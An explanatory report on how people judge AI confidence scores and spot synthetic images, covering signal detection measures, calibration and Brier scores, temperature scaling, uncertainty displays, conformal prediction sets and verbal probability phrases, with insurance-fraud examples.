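# How people read AI uncertainty and how well they recognise synthetic images and text

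## Judging a model's confidence and judging whether an image is real

People who act on the output of artificial intelligence must judge how far to trust a model's answer, based on the confidence figure or test results that come with it, and whether an image or text came from a machine. Researchers study both judgements with a shared set of measures. Some come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements on unclear evidence, and others come from the scoring of weather forecasts.

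A claims reviewer at an insurer might see a photo from a customer who reports a cracked phone, with the number 0.87 beside it. The number comes from a detector, which is software that judges whether content is synthetic, meaning that an AI model generated all or most of it. To interpret the score, the reviewer needs to know what 0.87 means and how often such scores have been right. The reviewer also has to look at the photo and judge whether it is real. Rejecting a real photo leaves an honest customer without a phone and may put them under suspicion of fraud, while accepting a synthetic one makes the insurer pay for damage that never happened.

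Although the score here is invented, the situation is ordinary. *The White Lie Effect*, a press release from the British insurer Admiral, describes jumps in phone claims around the launch of a new iPhone, and a claimant who used an AI filter to make a designer watch look damaged. Aviva (2026), another British insurer, reports a growing number of claims based on AI-generated images and uses AI tools under human oversight to catch them. Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) surveyed 300 US claims professionals at manager level or above. Of these, 65% said they used AI detection tools from outside vendors and 44% said they relied on manual review. Asked about their difficulties, 38% said the tools miss too many fraudulent submissions and 35% said they produce too many false positives. Verisk sells anti-fraud tools, and these are managers' opinions, so the figures show that both complaints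 are common but not how often the tools err.

### Hits, false alarms and the viewer's leaning

When viewers judge whether images are synthetic, their hit rate is the share of synthetic images they call synthetic, and their false-alarm rate is the share of real images they call synthetic. In insurance, a false alarm means dismissing a claimant's genuine photo or video as AI. The investigator Sarah Durkin expresses this worry in the trade-press report *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026).

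*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 untrained adults on photos of the kind people submit in civil disputes. Participants called about 65% of the synthetic images and 36% of the real ones synthetic. Neither rate means much alone, since a viewer who called every image synthetic would correctly identify all the synthetic ones.

Signal detection theory turns the pair into two more useful quantities. It assumes that each image leaves an impression somewhere on a single scale of how synthetic it looks. The impressions from real images scatter in a bell curve, and those from synthetic images scatter in another bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The viewer sets a cut-off and calls everything above it synthetic. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ (d-prime), and it measures how well the viewer tells synthetic from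 real. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Nobody can see the curves, but the two rates are enough to work both quantities out:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For this viewer, z(0.65) is 0.385 and z(0.36) is −0.358. That gives a d′ of about 0.74, which means the curves overlap heavily, and a c of about −0.01. A positive c means the viewer leans towards "real" and a negative c towards "synthetic", but this c is so close to zero that the viewer favours neither answer. Pure guessing gives a d′ of zero, and Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025), in *Accidents that never happened*, report roughly that value for car-damage photos, even among experienced professionals.

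Three viewers could be equally good at telling real images from synthetic ones but differ in how readily they call an image synthetic. The second might be more reluctant to do so than the first, and the third more inclined to.

| Viewer | d′ | c | Synthetic images missed, of 100 | Real images called synthetic, of 100 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.74 | 0 | 35 | 36 | 64.5% |
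| Reluctant | 0.75 | +0.5 | 55 | 19 | 63% |
| Suspicious | 0.75 | −0.5 | 19 | 55 | 63% |

The small difference in d′ comes from rounding to whole images. The reluctant viewer lets through 20 more synthetic photos than the even-handed one but wrongly flags 17 fewer honest customers. Which viewer is better for an insurer depends on what each mistake costs. Telling staff to be more suspicious will change c but won't by itself improve d′.

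The leaning can also change with the subject of the picture. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, viewers called 51.3% of real receipts synthetic and missed 29.1% of synthetic ones. For damaged electronics, such as cracked phones, they called 31.2% of real photos synthetic and missed 43.1% of synthetic ones. These rates give a c of about −0.3 for receipts and +0.16 for electronics. The values are imprecise because each category has fewer than 150 judgements of real images and fewer than 150 of synthetic ones, but viewers seem to be too suspicious of receipts and somewhat too trusting of photos of damaged electronics.

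Balanced accuracy, the last column of the table, is the average of accuracy on real items and accuracy on synthetic items. It is useful because plain accuracy depends on how many items of each kind the test contains. Tan and colleagues' image collection has 1,200 synthetic images and 200 real ones, so a model that always answered "synthetic" would have a plain accuracy of 86% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, recognised 32% of the synthetic images and never mislabelled a real one, so its plain accuracy was 42%, lower than its balanced accuracy of 66%.

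Balanced accuracy still mixes ability with leaning, though, and when the leaning is strong the mixture can hide a lot. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 general-purpose models the same portraits that 1,667 adults had judged. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had a d′ of 3.41, against 2.33 for adults in their twenties. Its balanced accuracy in the main run was 88.6%, and theirs was 88.5%. The model's c of −0.97 had used up the advantage: it labelled all 132 synthetic portraits correctly and 15 of the 66 real ones wrongly. (A perfect hit rate makes z infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count before applying the formulas. The d′ of 3.41 includes that correction, and a d′ from a near-perfect scorer always depends somewhat on the convention.)

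None of these measures includes the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are of the kind being looked for, such as the share of submitted photos that are synthetic. If half of 10,000 photos are synthetic, the even-handed viewer will flag 3,250 synthetic photos and 1,800 real ones. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are right, is then 64%. If only 1 in 100 photos is synthetic, the same viewer will flag 65 synthetic photos and 3,564 real ones, and the positive predictive value falls to about 2%.

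### Calibration and discrimination

A detector that gives a probability of "synthetic" also gives, in effect, its confidence in its own verdict. The 0.87 on the reviewer's screen is a verdict of "synthetic" at 87% confidence, and 0.20 would be a verdict of "real" at 80%. Confidence can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of verdicts that are correct, so about 87% of all verdicts at 87% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones.

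A model's confidence can match its overall accuracy without being higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two detectors judge the same ten phone photos and each gets seven right. Detector A gives every verdict 70% confidence. Detector B gives 95% to its seven right verdicts and 85% to its three wrong ones.

| | Confidence when right (7 cases) | Confidence when wrong (3 cases) | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
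|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 |
| Detector B | 95% | 85% | 0.29 | 0.219 |

Detector A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three wrong verdicts. Detector B is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 92% and an accuracy of 70%, yet anyone who knew to distrust every verdict below 90% confidence would catch all the errors. B is also easier to repair. With enough past cases whose truth is known, an engineer can replace its 95% and 85% with the accuracy observed at each level. Relabelling can't help A distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, because it gives every case the same number.

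Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, give it as

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

where the sum runs over the bins, nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the number of answers in all, and confₘ and accₘ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. With bins ten points wide, detector B's seven right answers contribute 0.7 × 0.05 and its three wrong ones 0.3 × 0.85, which makes 0.29. The result depends on the bins. If a single bin covered everything from 80% to 100%, the same ten answers would give 0.22. The measure also ignores direction, so a figure of 0.29 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or some of each.

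The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower Brier score is better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so A and B score almost the same despite having opposite faults. A reviewer who saw only their Brier scores could not tell which was which.

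Steyvers and colleagues measure discrimination alone with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, detector A has an AUC of 0.5, the value for chance, and detector B has an AUC of 1.

Real models show milder versions of these faults, sometimes in confusing combinations. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of 0.32 in the tests by Tan and colleagues, against 0.20 for the human viewers, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 55% as its stated confidence rose. But when Tan and colleagues merged each verdict and its confidence into one "looks synthetic" score, the model ranked a synthetic image above a real one 81% of the time, and people managed 69%. This ranking is about telling synthetic images from real ones, which is a different matter from telling right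 verdicts from wrong ones. Most of it came from the verdict itself. The model never labelled a real photo synthetic, so the bare verdict would have produced a figure of 79%. (The comparison with people has a weak spot as well: they rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the ratings to probabilities, counting a 5 as 83%, a number that no viewer had stated.)

Newer models have improved on this point. In the portrait test by Kim and colleagues, the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, was within 0.1 percentage points of its balanced accuracy, but its criterion (c) was +0.44. A model's average confidence can therefore match its accuracy even when it makes one kind of error far more readily than the other. Kim and colleagues sometimes call an even-handed criterion "calibration", which makes the two properties easy to confuse.

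### When a detector advises a person

People in many other jobs make judgments like the claims reviewer's. Clinicians read a model's probability that a scan shows disease, and intelligence analysts and officials read forecasts with a stated likelihood. Journalists decide whether a picture is fit to publish. Judges must rule on photographs and video that one side calls fabricated; Tan and colleagues cite a California court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and imposed sanctions for its submission. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, adds banks that accept photographs of cheques and employers that repay expenses based on a picture of a receipt. Many of these people never see the object itself and have little time for each case.

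When such a person gets a detector's score, judging the image also involves judging the model's confidence. The person and the detector each have a d′ and a criterion, and their criteria may differ widely. In the study by Kim and colleagues, adults of every age had a c near zero, meaning little bias towards either answer. Claude Fable 5 leaned heavily towards "synthetic" and GPT-5.6 Sol moderately towards "real", so the same label deserves different weight depending on which model gives it. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 115 of the 132 synthetic portraits and just one of the 66 real ones "synthetic", which makes that label strong evidence, and the likelihood ratio expresses how strong. Claude Fable 5 applied the label to nearly a quarter of the real photographs, so its "synthetic" is weaker evidence. Its "real" was never wrong in that run, while GPT-5.6 Sol's "real" was wrong for 17 synthetic portraits.

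A tendency to answer "real" or "fake" that is measured on portraits may not carry over to other kinds of picture, such as photos of phones. Tan and colleagues tested four general models on evidence photos. On average, the models recognised only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. A reviewer who trusted one of these models when it answered "real" would have passed nearly all of those fakes.

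Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between how well a model's own confidence matches its accuracy and how well readers' confidence in the model matches it. Readers can be badly calibrated even when the model's score is well calibrated, for example if the base rate changes. Suppose the reviewer's detector is well calibrated on a test set in which half the photos are synthetic, so a score of 0.87 there means an 87% chance that the photo is synthetic. If one photo in a hundred at the claims desk is synthetic, and the photos are otherwise of the same kind, the odds of 87 to 13 shrink by a factor of 99, and the same score corresponds to a chance of about 6%.

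Insurers' published fraud totals do not show what share of suspect claims involve synthetic photos. Aviva counted more than 18,400 suspect claims across its brands in 2025, covering every kind of claims fraud from staged collisions to inflated repair bills, but does not say how many involved a synthetic photo.

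## Showing how sure a model is about one case

A detector that shows 0.87 beside a photo of a cracked phone first gives the photo two raw scores, one for "synthetic" and one for "real". Software converts the scores into a probability, which an engineer may adjust, and a designer decides whether the reviewer sees a percentage, a coloured light or something else. Each step affects how far the reviewer can rely on the result.

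### Where the number comes from

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. Most modern ones are neural networks whose last layer produces one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of class i, and the sum runs over all the classes. With only two classes, the result depends on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 gives each class a probability of 50%, while a difference of 3 gives the higher-scoring class 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 95%.

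The softmax formula does not ensure that answers scored at 95% are right 95% of the time. For this reason, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call softmax values "pseudoprobabilities" in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Too little training data, biased data or an unsuitable architecture can make a network overconfident.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a model's probabilities. An engineer divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. The engineer chooses T by testing different values on labelled cases held out of training and keeping the one whose probabilities best fit the true labels. If the model is overconfident, T will be above 1, which moves every probability towards an even split. With two classes and a temperature of 2, a score difference of 3 becomes 1.5, and a probability of 95% becomes 82%.

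| Difference between the two raw scores | Confidence before scaling | Confidence with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

Temperature scaling can improve a detector's calibration but not its discrimination. The class with the higher score still has the higher score after scaling, so the verdicts and the accuracy don't change. With two classes, the cases also stay in the same order of confidence.

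The repair also works only for images like those the engineer used, because T is a single number that corrects the average overconfidence on one collection. Suppose that collection came from older image generators, and verdicts at 82% were right 82% of the time. A new generator then appears whose images look more like real photos. The detector may still produce a score difference of 3 in favour of "real", and the screen will then show 82% even if nearly all of these verdicts are wrong. Softmax cannot show that a picture is unfamiliar, because its probabilities add up to 1 for every picture.

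Language models offer two further ways to measure confidence. The first is the probability the model computes for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a question has five options labelled A to E, software can read off the probabilities of those letters and rescale them to add up to 1. This works badly when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once it has written that the answer should be C, the letter C becomes the likely next token, even if the reasoning was poor. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and also found that some companies' systems do not supply usable token probabilities.

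The alternative is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. The model writes this number as it writes any other text, and tends to use round numbers, as people do. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61.1%. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%. In the three models that allowed a comparison, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, stated confidence and token probabilities had similar calibration errors, though stated confidence was often slightly better. A model can also hedge in words such as "probably", which readers interpret differently.

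### Overconfidence on hard questions

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to test whether a model's stated confidence falls when a question gets harder. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the correct probability from US life tables. For each age in the range around the guess, they multiply the chance of living to that age by the chance of dying at it, then add the products. They can make a question harder by narrowing only the range.

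Across eleven models from 2024 and 2025, average confidence with the one-year window was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%, so the models were overconfident. With the twenty-year window they were underconfident, at 80.5% against a true 92.0%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Confidence changes too little with difficulty, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

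| Average on LifeEval | Six chat models | Five reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| True probability of being right | 52.8% | 54.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.150 | 0.037 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.48 | 0.94 |

Both groups guessed well, since the best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%, but they differed in how they judged their guesses. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 had an average confidence of 79.8% and a 53.0% chance of being right. Its confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence grew by almost one percentage point for every point of added difficulty. The reasoning models adjusted their confidence far better, although overconfidence still rose with difficulty in all five.

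Michael and colleagues also used five other sets of questions. Across all six, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. This nine-point gap is a poor guide to any single answer because it depends on the mix of questions. Most of the models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. Subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would therefore make the figures for easy questions worse.

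LifeEval is a limited test of models in general because all its questions are alike and the models may have seen the life tables in training. Newer models have since replaced all eleven that it tested. The gap between the chat models and the reasoning models gives some reason to expect better figures from the newer models, but users would need to test that on the kind of questions they ask.

### Randomness in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge

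LifeEval's one-year questions would be hard even for a model that had learned the life tables perfectly, because people of the same age and sex die at different ages. Researchers call this randomness in the data aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, for example because it was trained on few similar cases or is too simple to learn the pattern. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing the Unknown* that more examples can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not the randomness that remains for a given set of variables. Adding a variable, such as the person's health, might reduce that randomness, but extra variables tend to increase epistemic uncertainty because the model then has more to learn from the same number of examples.

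A reviewer's best next step depends on why the detector is unsure. It might be unsure about a phone photo because heavy compression has removed the details that separate real photos from synthetic ones. A sharper copy could then settle the matter. It might also be unsure because its training data contained almost nothing from that type of camera. In that case a sharper copy may not help, but a receipt or a look at the phone itself would. A score of 60% doesn't show which cause applies. A common way to find out is to train several models on the same task. If they all give about 60%, the uncertainty probably comes from the photo. If their answers range from 20% to 95%, the models have not learned enough to settle the case.

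Holstein and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to the two kinds. Participants estimated the price of a house, saw a price range from a simulated AI and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the middle of the range:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and settles on $350,000 has a weight of 0.5.

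In the first experiment, 80 people each priced 12 houses. Half were told that the width of the AI's range came from variability in the data, and the other half that it came from limits in the AI's knowledge. Everyone had to pass a comprehension check on the explanation. The wider the range, the less people moved towards the AI's estimate. When their own estimate lay outside the range, the weight of advice fell by about 0.03 for every ten percentage points of stated uncertainty in the data group and about 0.05 in the knowledge group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

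People changed their first estimate much less when it already lay inside the AI's range. Holstein and colleagues treat this as an effect of prior beliefs. It may also be sensible, since a range that includes someone's estimate gives them little reason to change it.

The second experiment, with another 80 people, compared a single price range with the same range plus two labels, one rating each kind of uncertainty from "very low" to "very high". The labels made no significant difference to average reliance (a weight of 0.45 with them and 0.48 without). Among the people who saw the labels, reliance fell with each step up in either kind of uncertainty. The average weight was 0.88 when both were very low. When both were very high, it was 0.18, and more than half of the answers ignored or nearly ignored the advice. Reliance did not differ significantly between the two kinds at any level.

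With 40 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a small difference. Treating equally wide ranges the same also isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who only has to name a price has reason to be equally cautious about both, whatever caused the width. The cause would matter if people could ask for more details about the house or consult a local agent, but the task didn't allow this.

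In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) did find that the kind of uncertainty mattered when they gave 240 people predictions of health insurance costs. Showing either kind lowered reliance compared with showing none, but randomness in the data lowered it more than gaps in knowledge did, the reverse of the weak trend in the first house-price experiment. Designers therefore can't assume that naming the source of the uncertainty will change reliance in a particular direction.

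### Percentages, intervals, dots and colours

The same uncertainty can look very different on a screen. Suppose a model predicts what it will cost to repair the phone.

| Format | What the reviewer might see | What the reviewer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% likely to cost more than £150" | Whether 80% is high enough to act on |
| Interval | "£110 to £290 (95% interval)" | That the width shows the uncertainty, and what 95% refers to |
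| Frequency dot plot | 20 dots along a price scale, 16 of them above £150 | What share of the dots lies above the price that matters |
| Colour or glyph (a small symbol) | A yellow light, or a blurred icon | Which range of probabilities the colour or blur stands for |
| Confidence label | "Confidence in this forecast: low" | How much to discount the forecast |

The choice between some of these formats may matter less than the quality of the numbers. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to classify individuals from census, credit or school records, for example by judging whether a student would pass a course. One group worked alone, another saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a display of its uncertainty. The prediction raised accuracy a lot. The uncertainty display raised it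 a little more, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their own answers also tracked their accuracy most closely in the group that saw the display.

In a second experiment with 600 people, the researchers compared a needle with a dot plot, and a single probability with a whole distribution. Neither choice affected accuracy. They had expected the distribution and the dot plot to improve accuracy because those displays contain more information.

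These results come from unusually good conditions. Marusich and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each case by making 100 slightly altered copies of it and looking at how much the model's probabilities varied. They checked the quality of these estimates against the true labels before showing them to anyone. A working system doesn't have the true labels, and the researchers themselves call the method reckless without them. The small gain is therefore roughly what good uncertainty estimates can achieve, and an ordinary confidence score will probably help less.

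Dot plots are one kind of frequency format, which replaces "80%" with something like "16 out of 20". The evidence for these formats is mixed. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, summarise a skin cancer screening task by Cao and colleagues in which frequencies helped people adjust their reliance on the AI. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, also cite work by Cao and colleagues but consider the advantage of frequencies unproven.

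Markus and colleagues, at RWTH Aachen University, compared numbers with colours. Their 104 participants played customer service agents for a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters and chose a reply to each of ten emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies to each email. Beside each reply, 53 participants saw a decimal number and 51 saw a traffic light. The AI ranked the correct reply first for eight emails and second for the other two.

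The two groups differed significantly on three emails. The number group did better on the fourth email (96% chose correctly, against 80% of the traffic-light group) and the sixth (96% against 84%), while the traffic-light group did better on the ninth (88% against 66%). The groups' ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly.

The way the lights grouped the scores may explain part of this. On the ninth email, the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43. Both received a yellow light, which meant people should compare them, while the decimals favoured the first reply, which was wrong. On another email, the top twoReplies scored 0.50 and 0.24 and received yellow and red lights, so the correct reply carried a warning colour. A traffic light hides differences between scores within a colour and exaggerates differences at the border between colours. The evidence is thin, however. The paper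 is inconsistent about whether the AI's other error was on the fourth or the sixth email, and none of the three differences would remain significant after a strict correction for testing so many emails.

Colours can also carry an unintended meaning. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, studied forecasts that combine measured variability with a forecaster's own confidence. An expert might distrust a forecast for reasons the statistics leave out, such as a model that ignores the season. In three experiments, a total of 923 people played the operator of an electricity grid in an area at risk of wildfire. They saw a chart of past wind speed with a 50% interval for the next hour and decided whether to shut off a circuit in case the wind passed 50 miles per hour. Their pay made a shutdown worthwhile once the chance of such wind exceeded about 35%.

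In the first experiment, some charts had a text label that gave the forecaster's confidence as low or high. When the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, a "low" label made people more likely to shut off the circuit than no label did. When the chance was 50% or 75%, it made them less likely to. On the percentages alone, both shifts were towards the worse-paying choice, but the experiment did not address how much a forecaster's doubts should change the decision. A "high" label had little effect except when the chance was 95%, where it made shutdowns more likely.

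The second experiment added glyphs to the text label and showed the level of confidence through their colour, blur or transparency. The third dropped the label and applied similar effects directly to the interval. Most versions worked much like the text alone, except for transparent glyphs and a dark "fog" around the interval. The researchers used fog because ordinary blur makes an interval look wider, which would have changed the forecast. With both exceptions, the difference between low and high confidence affected decisions more when the risk was small and less when it was large. Decisions did not differ consistently between "medium" and "high" confidence. Participants found that the red, yellow and green scheme suggested danger more strongly than the other formats did. A red light for an unreliable forecast of calm weather could therefore be misread as a warning of high wind.

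Readers can misread an interval if they don't know which part of the chart to look at. Rollwagen and colleagues tested a scheduling tool with 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of whom managed wards or helped manage them. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next month. Each participant used one version with only a forecast line, one with a shaded 95% band around the line, and one that added a comparison of past forecasts with actual outcomes.

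Participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The average was 5.00 without the band, 3.94 with it, and 4.44 with both the band and the past forecasts. The 4.44 average was not significantly different from either of the others.

The staff's answers suggest that their lower confidence came from confusion, though lower confidence can be a good result when forecasts are shaky and people have been too sure of themselves. They were very good at finding the days that needed action, with or without the band. But when asked which day had the most or least uncertain forecast, they often chose the day on which the band was highest or lowest and ignored its width. A note in the tool explained how to read the band, but people who had read it still made this mistake. Some who understood the band still could not see its use, and one asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another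 would plan extra staff for days on which the forecast of absences was uncertain. The sample is small, and the researchers drew the bands by hand for the test. Even so, most participants were experienced planners with a practical reason to understand the chart, and a tool that suggested extra staff when the band was wide might have helped them more.

### Prediction sets

Instead of one label and a number, a model can give a list of possible labels that gets longer as the model becomes more uncertain. Conformal prediction is a method for building these lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the right label at a chosen rate (the coverage).

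Suppose an insurer's model sorts phone photos into four types of damage, and the insurer wants the set to contain the right type 90% of the time.

1. The engineer collects 99 labelled photos that the model did not see in training.
2. For each photo, the engineer computes an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. If the model gave the true label 70%, the error score is 0.30.
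3. The engineer sorts the 99 error scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the threshold. Say it is 0.80.
4. For a new photo, the software keeps every label whose error score would be 0.80 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 20%.

| New photo | Cracked screen | Water damage | Bent frame | Swollen battery | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 4% | 2% | 1% | Cracked screen |
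| B | 55% | 27% | 12% | 6% | Cracked screen, water damage |
| C | 29% | 27% | 23% | 21% | All four |

The engineer uses the 90th score because the new photo brings the total to 100. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, the error score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label. For other numbers of cases, the engineer finds which score to use by adding one to the number of cases, multiplying by the desired coverage and rounding up. This works even if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated or poor, though a poor model produces longer sets.

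The guarantee applies to the average over many new photos and many possible collections of 99. Any one collection gives a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too loose, and with 99 cases the actual coverage is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. Coverage can also vary between types of case. If 80% of the photos are easy and their sets contain the truth 96% of the time, the sets for the hard photos could contain it only 66% of the time and overall coverage would still be 90%. The method therefore does not measure uncertainty for the individual patient, although Hullman and colleagues note that applied researchers sometimes describe it that way.

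The guarantee fails on new kinds of data for the same reason that temperature scaling does. If a new phone model arrives whose damage looks different, its photos are no longer equally likely to fall at every place in the ranking. Some versions of the method give more weight to the most relevant old cases, which requires some knowledge of how the data has changed. Others adjust the threshold after recent misses, which requires someone to find out the correct answers for recent cases.

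Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether conformal sets help people. They recruited 450 participants for three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and deciding what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the target coverage of the two kinds of list so that neither would help more just because it contained the right answer more often. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.68 labels for objects, 2.49 for emotions and 1.82 for names.

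People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three fixed labels in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. People with conformal sets were also 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations more accurate than people working alone. Conformal sets did not consistently save time.

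Most of the benefit came from cases where the set contained a single label. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with a version of the method that produced longer sets, averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. This makes it hard to separate the effect of showing people how sure the model was from the effect of giving them its answer, which the sets often did. No group saw the top answer with a percentage beside it, so the trial doesn't show that a set is better than an ordinary confidence score. People did better with the sets than alone, but that doesn't mean they did better than the model, whose first choice in the emotion task was right 67.2% of the time.

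People also use prediction sets in different ways. Zhang and colleagues presented an experiment on AI-assisted image labelling at CHI 2024, a human-computer interaction conference. According to Hullman and colleagues, some participants who received prediction sets said they chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only the labels in the set. If the set leaves out the right label, people who consider only its labels will be wrong, while those who have already chosen the right label may keep it or may drop it because it isn't in the set.

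Hullman and colleagues see this variety as a sign of a basic problem: the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. A calibrated probability leads directly to a decision once someone has weighed the consequences, at least if that person has no relevant information that the model lacks. But a prediction set doesn't show which of its members is more likely.

Suppose a doctor receives a photo of a skin condition and has to decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Missing a melanoma costs 100 units of harm, and an unnecessary referral costs 10, so referral is the better choice if the chance of melanoma is above about 9%. A calibrated probability of 4% would settle the question, and the doctor would not refer. Now suppose the doctor instead sees a set with 90% coverage that contains psoriasis and melanoma. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies a person might follow,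 and with these figures they disagree:

- A doctor who treats both members as equally likely puts melanoma at 50% and refers the patient.
- A doctor who prepares for the worst case in the set also refers, because a missed melanoma is worse than a wasted appointment.
- A doctor who starts from experience might have put psoriasis at 38%, melanoma at 2% and everything else at 60%. If this doctor shares out the 90% between the two members in the same proportions, melanoma comes to 4.5%, and there is no referral.

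The last doctor also misreads coverage by applying the 90% to this particular set, although the figure holds only on average. Preparing for the worst may suit a cautious clinic, but when sets are long it would send many healthy patients to specialists.

The gains that Cresswell and colleagues measured are compatible with this objection, because people can benefit from a tool without using it in the best way. The participants in their study practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after every choice, so they could learn how often a single-label set was right and how much attention a longer one deserved. Hullman and colleagues' ideal user has this kind of knowledge about how often each label is true when a given set appears. A claims reviewer who seldom finds out whether a photo was real has no such chance to learn this. Showing the probability of each label beside the set would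 supply part of this knowledge, but Cresswell and colleagues left those numbers out to isolate the effect of the sets.

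## Uncertainty expressed in words

A language model can write "probably" or "I'm not sure" where another system would show a percentage or a list of labels. People can read such phrases without training, but different people attach very different probabilities to the same phrase. Psychologists measured these differences decades before chatbots existed.

### How readers interpret "likely"

In 1961, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs whether a CIA plan to topple the Castro government in Cuba would work, and they told him it had a "fair chance". Good Judgment, a forecasting company, uses this story in its workshops. According to *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, people at one workshop took the phrase to mean a probability of anywhere from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

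A phrase is also vague to a single reader. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) described this vagueness with a membership function, which rates how well a phrase fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). To find a person's function for "likely", they showed the person two spinners with different probabilities and asked which one the word described better, and by how much. They also asked for the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could mean. The range was typically about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

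*Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, a review by Budescu and Wallsten (1995), reports that interpretations of probability phrases vary far more between readers than they do for the same reader on different occasions. Readers agree most on phrases that mean something close to 0%, 50% or 100%. Speakers also vary in the phrases they choose. In one experiment, 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities.

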